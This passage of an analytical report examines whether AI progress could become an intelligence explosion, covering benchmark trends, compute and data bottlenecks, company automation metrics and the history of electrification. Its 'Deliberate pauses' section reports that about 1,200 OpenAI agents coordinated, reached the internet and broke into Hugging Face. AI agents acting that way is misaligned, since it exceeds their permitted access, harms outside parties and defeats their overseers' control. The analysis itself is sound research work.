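where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rises at a steady pace, the score stays near zero, climbs quickly once ability approaches the difficulty, and flattens near 100%. The odds of success, by contrast, grow by the same factor every month.

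ARC-AGI-3 roughly follows this pattern. If we treat the scores as probabilities, the odds of success were 1 to 199 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They roughly tripled each month from March to July, then grew by a factor of about 2.7 a month. Three points can't establish a trend, but steady, though extremely fast, progress could explain them without a sudden leap.

A bounded score is good evidence of when models became able to do a kind of task, and it compares models well in the middle of its range. It gives little idea of how much they improved before they solved anything or after they had solved nearly everything. Scores also depend on the software used to run the model. On the same day, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A reader who compared the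 March score with 99.9% would attribute to the model some of the improvement that came from the software.

### What developers choose to test and release

Critics argue that the record of AI progress is smooth partly because of how developers test and release models. Researchers write tests that today's models can partly solve, get credit for each small improvement, and stop using the tests once they become too easy. Companies can also release a model in several versions instead of one. These practices smooth the record only for abilities that people already measure.

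More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing a line between successive records so that every day had equal weight, and its conclusions held. It has no similar way to correct for the choice of tests, and three of its four measures draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

Progress looks less impressive on tasks that are harder to check, and it also shows no sign of a sudden jump there. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success on real research tasks rose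 from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. This improvement is rapid, but it implies a time horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's own work, not a week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between real work and benchmark forecasts is widening.

Companies choose when to release their models, so the public record can hide a jump in capability or show one that didn't happen. If a firm holds back a strong model for six months, the public sees a plateau and then a leap, even if the firm's internal progress was steady. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single step with Claude Mythos, a spring 2026 model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. When he includes the company's unreleased models,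 he thinks the record looks like a continuing acceleration.

METR, which had access to those models, found that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that the underlying tests are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine much of the basis for its conclusions.

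Public scores now give a similar figure. Anthropic's best ECI score rose about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 (from 126.5 to 146.9), then about 24 points a year until November 2026 (to 174), which is 1.9 times as fast. However, Anthropic was about three points behind the overall record in September 2025, so some of its later gain was catching up, and the result depends heavily on one very strong model at the end of the period.

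### What a smooth record implies

Reasoning models are the closest thing in this record to a new insight, so they help test whether one discovery could produce a sudden jump. The jump they produced was small. In September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models, equal to about nine months of the older models' progress. The steeper slope then added about 16 points over the next two years, more than three times the initial jump. If later discoveries are similar, they will mostly make progress faster, and people will have months to notice.

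This smooth record counts against a jump from a single insight within the methods that companies already fund heavily. It hardly affects Byrnes's argument about a different kind of algorithm, because the ECI and METR's time horizons track language models, and steady progress in one technology can precede a sudden advance from another.

The record has even less bearing on an explosion driven by automated research. While people still do most of the research, AI's contribution changes the trend very little, whether or not an explosion follows once AI does most of it. The 90% prediction interval for the ECI in November 2026 extends about 6 points above the trend. If AI doubled the pace of progress from 14 points a year to 28, scores would take about five months to rise above that range. If it raised the pace by only a tenth, they would take more than four years.

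## What could stop automated AI research from accelerating itself

Past trends are weak evidence of what will happen once AI does most AI research. In Chan and colleagues' equation, progress then accelerates whenever *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. But the equation assumes that research requires only thinking and that any number of researchers can work at once. AI research also needs time, data and chips for experiments, and some of its tasks may be beyond AI for years. Any of these constraints could hold back an explosion even if *r* seems high enough.

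### Experiments need chips

A company that suddenly had a million automated researchers would still have the same chips to test their ideas on. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Researchers can learn as much from fewer experiments by designing them more carefully, but eventually they have to test their ideas on a large model.

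Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, so they could measure how strongly the companies shifted from people to chips. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which means that labour replaces chips easily. Their alternative estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

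The answer reverses because the baseline counts computing power, while the alternative counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same and a company buys a hundred times as much computing power per researcher. That is a strong response to the lower price, with an elasticity of 2. Now suppose that its largest model has also become a hundred times bigger and that useful experiments have to grow with it. Each experiment then costs ten times as much, yet the company still runs the same number per researcher, so the elasticity is 0.

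If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion still only requires *r* to be above 1. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

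The limit may be high, though. If chips account for two-thirds of research spending at the start and the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour is 0.5, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by at most 1.5. The limit rises to about 5 at an elasticity of 0.8 and about 38 at 0.9. An elasticity just below 1 would therefore rule out endless acceleration but still allow a very large increase in research effort.

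The data can't settle which estimate is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the alternative one badly. The baseline estimate is also uncertain, since it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently.

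Researchers could get around the shortage by learning from smaller experiments. If they can predict how an idea will perform from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test needs. But this increases the number of experiments only once. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn more from each chip. If it did so quickly enough, the number of useful experiments would grow along with the number of researchers, and it would no longer matter how poorly researchers and experiments substitute for each other.

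### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Chips might also limit how much a better algorithm helps, because some algorithms have a larger advantage at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computing power that an LSTM did to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a better level. By contrast, the choice between two common optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training, made about the same difference at every size.

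According to Cunningham and colleagues, the same research puts algorithmic progress at about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. If research staff grew 2.4-fold a year, *r* would be slightly below 0.5 for small runs and a little above 1 for the largest. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because a company that stopped buying chips today would still have an enormous number. But the higher figure comes from a period when training runs kept growing, and some of those gains might not have happened if the runs had stayed the same size.

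In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Researchers usually assume that ability *C* is the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training computing power *T*. Suppose instead that

C = min(A, T) × T

so that *A* improves ability only until it equals *T*. The table uses invented numbers.

| Efficiency (A) | Computing power (T) | Ability if C = A × T | Ability if C = min(A, T) × T |
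|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

In the third row, automated researchers have made algorithms ten times better, but the company has gained nothing. Someone who saw only the first two rows could not tell the two formulas apart.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer the counterargument that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were buying ever more chips and had no reason to look for any other kind. The companies also couldn't have tested algorithms that needed more chips than they had. An AI told to improve itself with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. The optimiser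 result at least suggests that progress would slow rather than stop.

### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli, whose simulations produced an explosion in 49% of cases, sets chips for experiments aside and asks what happens while people still have to do part of the research. If *a* is the share of research tasks that AI can do and *L* is the number of human researchers, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise total research effort above

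L / (1 − a)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With his value of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, and automating 90% allows about a 370-fold one. The limit rises so fast because all the human researchers move to the tasks that remain. The AI workforce has to grow too, so efficiency (research per unit of computing power) and capability (the share of tasks AI can do) each have a condition to meet:

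e / g > 1

(k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × g) > 1

The letters *e*, *h* and *g* are yearly growth rates on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 means doubling every year:

- *e* is growth in efficiency, 0.92.
- *g* is growth in research staff, 0.86.
- *h* is growth in the time horizon, 1.93.
- *s* is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from software, 0.46.
- *k* measures how quickly the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer, 1.31. At this value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

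These figures produce the efficiency returns of 1.07 and capability returns of 3.45 mentioned earlier. The 95% interval for capability runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so even the capability condition might fail. Only the capability condition held in 37% of the simulations, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in another 7%. Slow efficiency progress was therefore by far the more common reason that an explosion didn't happen.

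Only one of Tadepalli's four sources on efficiency measures the relevant quantity, the rate at which the computing power needed to run a model at a given standard has fallen. He combined it with three estimates about training because it covers few models and a short period. Using that source alone would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.36. He also measures staff growth over a different period, largely since late 2022, whereas the data on computing power run only from April 2024 to November 2025.

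The capability result depends on a more questionable assumption, that AI masters tasks in order of length. Choosing which project to pursue may take a good researcher an afternoon, yet still be beyond an AI that can finish a week of programming. The 96 tasks on which *k* is based come from METR's tests, so they probably include little such work. But a few tasks that AI couldn't do wouldn't prevent a burst. If people had to do 5% of the work forever, research effort could still grow about 2,200-fold under the formula. If extra work on some tasks couldn't make up for less work on others at all, the limit would be 20-fold, provided that the human researchers were equally good at the remaining tasks.

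Tadepalli's model leaves out chips for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely, but other simplifications make it look less likely. In the model, AI never takes over research completely, and an AI with better judgement than any person counts only as a more efficient AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give such judgement a prominent role in their forecasts.

### Research takes time

The equations for a software explosion treat improvement as continuous, so that better software speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls the time this takes the "generation time". He proves that ability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough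 to fit infinitely many generations into a finite period. This can't happen if generations have any minimum length, however much each one adds.

Hardly anyone expects infinite ability, so the practical question is how short a round of automated research can become. Suppose that each round doubles software quality, that the first takes six months, and that each later round is 20% shorter than the one before until it reaches a minimum length. Software quality initially grows at a rate of fourfold a year. That rate eventually rises to 16-fold a year if the minimum is three months, or about 4,000-fold if it is one month.

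If each new model takes some minimum time to build, faster progress also requires a bigger improvement from one model to the next. Near the end of Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, software gets twice as good about every two weeks. If building a new model still took three months, each model would have to be roughly 64 times as good as the one before.

Ord thinks the minimum length of a round will differ greatly from one part of AI development to another. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better way to train the model takes months, and a successor to today's chipmaking technology could take decades. He expects the quickest improvements to run out soon if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up while AI shortens the rounds, continue at a fast but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He also warns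 that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, since it would pack a decade of progress into each year.

Rounds might stay long because researchers can't split the work into ever more parallel tasks, a limit that Chan and colleagues' equation leaves out. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Philip Trammell argues that such limits could delay an explosion. Besides the usual questions of how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much additional research helps, he asks how quickly better technology raises the limit on parallel work.

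A research project might consist of 30 experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last. If each experiment takes two days of thought and five days on the chips, the project takes 210 days. Researchers who thought instantly would cut this to 150 days, and adding more of them would cut it no further. A better researcher who also thought instantly might reach the same result in ten experiments and finish in 50 days. Limits on parallel work are therefore a bigger problem for an explosion that comes from running more copies of an AI than for one that comes from making each copy smarter.

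The effect on *r* could be large. Suppose the number of AI researchers has reached the limit and each 1% improvement in software raises the limit by only 0.5%. Useful research effort then grows half as fast as the AI workforce, so an *r* of 1.4 has the same effect as an *r* of 0.7, and progress slows. Nobody has good data on how fast the limit would rise.

Some early evidence suggests that extra AI labour soon stops helping. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and spending more on them kept producing gains for longer. The data on the agents' progress come from a single run, and a better model might find improvements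 that these agents missed.

### Running short of data

Cunningham and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether a shortage of training data will also hold AI models back. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would relieve a shortage by themselves. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. If Millidge is right, estimates of *r* credit software with gains that came from data, so they are too high for an explosion in which companies stopped collecting new data.

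Some improvements in data can happen only once, such as filtering bad text out of the training data. Others may continue, since AI could write new problems and build environments for training later models. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but much less well for knowledge that professionals have never written down or tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at such tasks. Much of AI research is easy to check, so a shortage of data is more likely to limit an explosion to fields like it than to prevent one there.

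### Which limit is likeliest to bind

Chips for experiments look like the most probable limit. They are scarce from the start of an explosion, whereas the limits on generation time and data may matter only later. Algorithms whose benefits appear only at scale make the shortage worse. Ho and Whitfill's correction gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research, which cut their estimates to a third. Tadepalli's figure for efficiency returns is only 1.07, so by the same rough arithmetic, a weight of just a tenth would push it below 1. The evidence for ranking chips first is still weak, because no study has directly measured how much AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

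The stock of chips would keep growing, and Davidson and colleagues show how higher output can pay for more research. But new chips and data centres take much longer to build than new software. Data centres also face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. More chips could therefore keep progress accelerating, but probably over years rather than months.

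The most useful experiment would randomise computing budgets, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, and also vary the amount of labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. However, we would learn very little from doubling. The table shows how much total research rises when labour increases and chips stay fixed, if labour and chips start with equal shares of spending.

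| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |

To test how much chips would limit a software explosion, a company would have to give some teams a hundred times as much AI labour as others, with the same chips, and then check whether their discoveries still worked on much larger models. If the extra labour only doubled what the teams discovered, chips would severely limit a software explosion, but if it multiplied their useful discoveries thirtyfold, the main objection to such an explosion would be much weaker. The company could easily tell those two results apart, although no manager could reliably tell a 1.3-fold increase from a 1.5-fold one.

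## How much AI speeds up AI research today

No company has published an experiment like that. Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research come from staff surveys, usage records and benchmark scores, most of which the companies collect themselves. The evidence suggests that AI already speeds up the research noticeably, but probably not enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people and chips. AI fairly clearly helps, but its distance from that threshold is much less certain.

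### How much help would be enough

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated how strong the software loop has to be. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and ask how much more productive research must become with each one-point rise in the index. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if

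r × p × c > 1

- *r* is the returns to research. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, and research inputs such as staff and chips also roughly tripled, so *r* is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.
- *p* is the rise in research productivity from one more ECI point.
- *c* is the number of ECI points that developers gain when algorithms become *e* times (about 2.7 times) as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 6.5.

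They took the 6.5 from the relation between models' ECI scores and the computing power used in training, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does. The condition then becomes

p > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

or about 15% per point. (The percentages here are logarithmic, so the exact figure is nearer 17%.)

To gain one point from algorithms alone, developers have to make them about 15% more efficient. When *r* is 1, keeping up the same pace then takes about 15% more research effort, because ideas have become harder to find. Progress speeds up if the better model raises research productivity by more than that, and slows if it raises it by less, unless the company brings in more people or chips. Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

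### What a fourfold gain implies

Nobody has measured *p* directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks). Anthropic staff surveyed for it said that Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is

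ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. To reach 15% per point over the same 16 points, staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive.

A loop below the threshold can still more than double the long-run effect of human research, though continued progress still depends on people adding effort. At about 9% per point (0.0866 before rounding), the loop's strength is 0.0866 × 6.5, or about 0.56. If human researchers make algorithms 10% better, the improved AI eventually adds another 5.6%, which leads to another 3.2%, and so on, for a total of about 23%.

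The fourfold figure is the weakest input, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR (2026) had already found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about risk, citing the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so these criticisms don't automatically apply to the Mythos Preview survey, though people find it difficult to estimate their own productivity in either case.

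Even if the staff were right about their own productivity, research productivity would rise less, because research also needs chips. If staff work has a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in that work multiplies total research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6, which is only 3% per ECI point. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

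However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points made research 25% more productive and the next eight multiplied productivity by 3.2. Productivity would still rise fourfold in total, but the gain over the second half would be 14.5% per point, almost exactly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is growing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

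### How uncertain the threshold is

The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows what it would be under other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with research inputs still tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research (r) | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Main training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
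| 3-fold | Main training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All of model development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All of model development, by a later estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point is already enough. The result therefore depends on the choice between published estimates that differ by a factor of three or more. The tenfold estimate covers more of what developers now do, including work after a model's main training run, but estimates of the computing power used for models released since 2024 are poor.

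Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than threefold a year and progress isn't, *r* is lower and the threshold higher. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they don't know how large the share is. A 100-fold rise from 0.01% to 1% would barely affect total research effort, but one from 0.3% to 30% would greatly increase it.

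They consider the 6.5 the best-measured input. It also passes a simple check. At that value, algorithms that improve threefold a year and training runs that grow four- to fivefold should add 16 to 18 points a year, not far above the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI observes. But the 6.5 would be wrong for an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips if better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs.

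Chan and colleagues also judge that productivity gains are still below the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. That seems the best reading of the evidence, although one better measurement could eliminate the estimated gap or make it several times larger.

### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. They measure quite different things.

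| Measure | Latest figure | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 | Code that Anthropic has approved for use |
| Anthropic: work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from about 1% or less | Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises |
| OpenAI: "automated research intern" | Goal reached by September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
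| OpenAI: agent running time | 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026 | Eight-hour days of running time, whether or not the work is any good |

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company derived it from internal records such as Slack messages and rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level the 26% refers to, it "leads". More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and Anthropic found none at AL5, so nearly two-thirds is at AL3, where people still direct Claude closely.

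Mint reports that the share was under 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues put it at 1% in March. Either way, it rose to about a quarter within roughly half a year.

The 26% doesn't measure how much faster research gets. If it were a share of staff time, and Claude's part took nobody any time, the same people could do at most 35% more work overall, plus whatever they gained from collaborating with Claude on the rest. The gain would be smaller if Claude mostly led extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, such as another round of checks.

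OpenAI defines its "research intern" as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. This may be closer to Anthropic's "collaborates" than to "leads". People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher that would also work under human supervision.

OpenAI's usage data show that its research staff's use of agents has grown quickly. Before June 2026, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. The top tenth of staff by usage each used more than $7,000 worth a day.

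Running time and spending are poor measures of whether the agents are useful, since an agent that makes no progress still adds to both. A drop in researchers' requests for human help is less direct evidence but more persuasive. Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, apparently without taking them to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. If the agents had given bad answers, researchers would presumably have gone back to their colleagues.

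### More activity than progress

Anthropic's figures for AI's effect are smaller the more directly they measure research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in lines of code merged per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card reported a fourfold gain in productivity. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

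These figures can all be right. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. Writing code eight times as fast helps much less if people still have to review it. And if staff work has a one-third weight in research output and chips have the rest, even a true fourfold gain in staff productivity would speed up research only about 1.6 times, which fits the company's judgement. A gain below twofold over 16 ECI points is less than 4.5% per point, well below the 15% threshold and lower than every alternative in the table.

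OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of agent use. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company had many more chips to run them on. Agents still need a lot of supervision. Over the latest six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what researchers asked agents to do. This fits Ramez Naam's argument that real research work is lagging behind the benchmarks.

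Surveys of other workers show smaller gains than Anthropic's. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. A year earlier, METR had measured the effect directly and found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers. The tools have since improved so much that we can infer almost nothing about today's agents from that result. The calculation depends on how much one further step in AI ability adds to research, which no comparable study has measured.

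### What agents can do alone

AI systems do best on research tasks with a clear score. In the system cards that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, models generally beat people who had eight to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish, though it may take them days.

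AI has become much better at reproducing published work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model must use a paper's code and data to rerun the work and confirm the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had come close to the maximum score 15 months later. This is useful practice for research, but other people have already chosen the question and the method.

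Evidence on original research is thinner. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. This is impressive, although workshops usually accept weaker papers than the conferences that host them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, though a highly rated idea can still fail when somebody tries it. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who studied four attempts at autonomous research and found problems with both the AI's judgement and its execution.

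AI's research judgement may be improving, too. Anthropic compared how well Claude and human researchers made AI research decisions, and Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. If this holds up elsewhere, it matters more than another rise in the amount of code AI writes, because poor judgement is one of the main reasons to expect that agents will need people for years. But the comparison is Anthropic's own work, and choosing well at a given point in a project is easier than deciding which project to start.

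### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also slow the loop on purpose. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated with one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tightened security. On 7 August, OpenAI added further restrictions because of early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the restrictions changed which models OpenAI worked on much more than how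 much it trained. Anthropic expects its own automation figures to change if companies coordinate to slow down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed.

### What outsiders can check

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough outside check so far. Its finding, described earlier, that progress had become 1.9 times as fast doesn't contradict Anthropic's view that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. METR's figure covers progress from every cause, including extra chips and staff, while Anthropic was estimating only what AI contributed. METR's figure also covers a later period. According to Globaia, it is higher than the figure in one of Anthropic's own system cards mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

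Anthropic redacted most of the evidence needed to separate AI's contribution from the other causes. The company told METR that it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. More disclosure would help outsiders judge the conclusions, but it might not settle whether they are right.

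*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all of it comes from patchy, voluntary company releases. CSET warns that this may make it difficult to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

Companies could, without describing their methods, publish the share of their research spending that goes on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues show how this share could replace the staff survey. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share indicates how much 1% more AI labour adds to its research. Older estimates suggest that a model one ECI point better is worth about 15 to 30% more copies of the previous model. A company that spent 10% of its research budget on running AI would then gain only 1.5 to 3% in research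 effort from each point.

To reach the 15% threshold, it would have to spend at least half its research budget this way, and at the lower estimate even the whole budget would fall slightly short. The exact share is doubtful because the estimates are out of date and come from two separate studies. But if companies reported this share every few months, outsiders could see how quickly, if at all, they were moving towards having AI do most of their research. There are currently no public data on it, only OpenAI's statement that a related share grew 100-fold.

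## How fast useful technologies and AI systems spread

New technology usually takes much longer to change how people work outside the AI companies than inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor draw heavily on the history of electricity in describing four stages between the laboratory and the economy. AI is spreading faster than electricity did by most measures, but most firms still use it lightly, and few report any effect on their results.

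### Forty years to electrify a factory

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the generators that supplied electric power. In 1899, electricity lit only 3% of American homes and drove less than 5% of factory machinery, and both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

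The figures below combine two histories, Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) and David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

| Year | Electricity's share of the power driving American factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1883 | Probably the first use in a factory |
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | Just under 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
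| About 1920 | 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and the whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. Devine shows that this achieved little because driving the machinery probably accounted for only about a twentieth of the cost of production. Halving that expense would have cut total costs by only 2.5%.

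The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and keep the rest of the factory running when one machine broke down. In 1901, an engineering professor summarised manufacturers' reports of 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. But individual motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of shared ones, and in the 1890s most engineers advised against them for all but the largest machines. Some engineers still defended shared motors in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine ran its old shafts from an electric motor until 1962.

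Productivity followed the new layouts more closely than it followed the use of electricity. Between 1909 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power roughly doubled, but output per hour of work rose by only 12%, compared with 72% over the next ten years. David found that the spread of individual motors was strongly associated with the productivity surge of the 1920s. Manufacturers were also mechanising the movement of materials in those years, so electric motors don't account for all of the gain.

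Some of the delay was outside factory owners' control. The main components of a general electricity supply were not all in place until around 1902. The real price of electric power fell by 1.3% a year in the decade before that, 6.8% a year in the decade after, and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that manufacturers who electrified became more productive than those who did not. It attributes delays in adoption partly to the need for better transmission and better access to finance.

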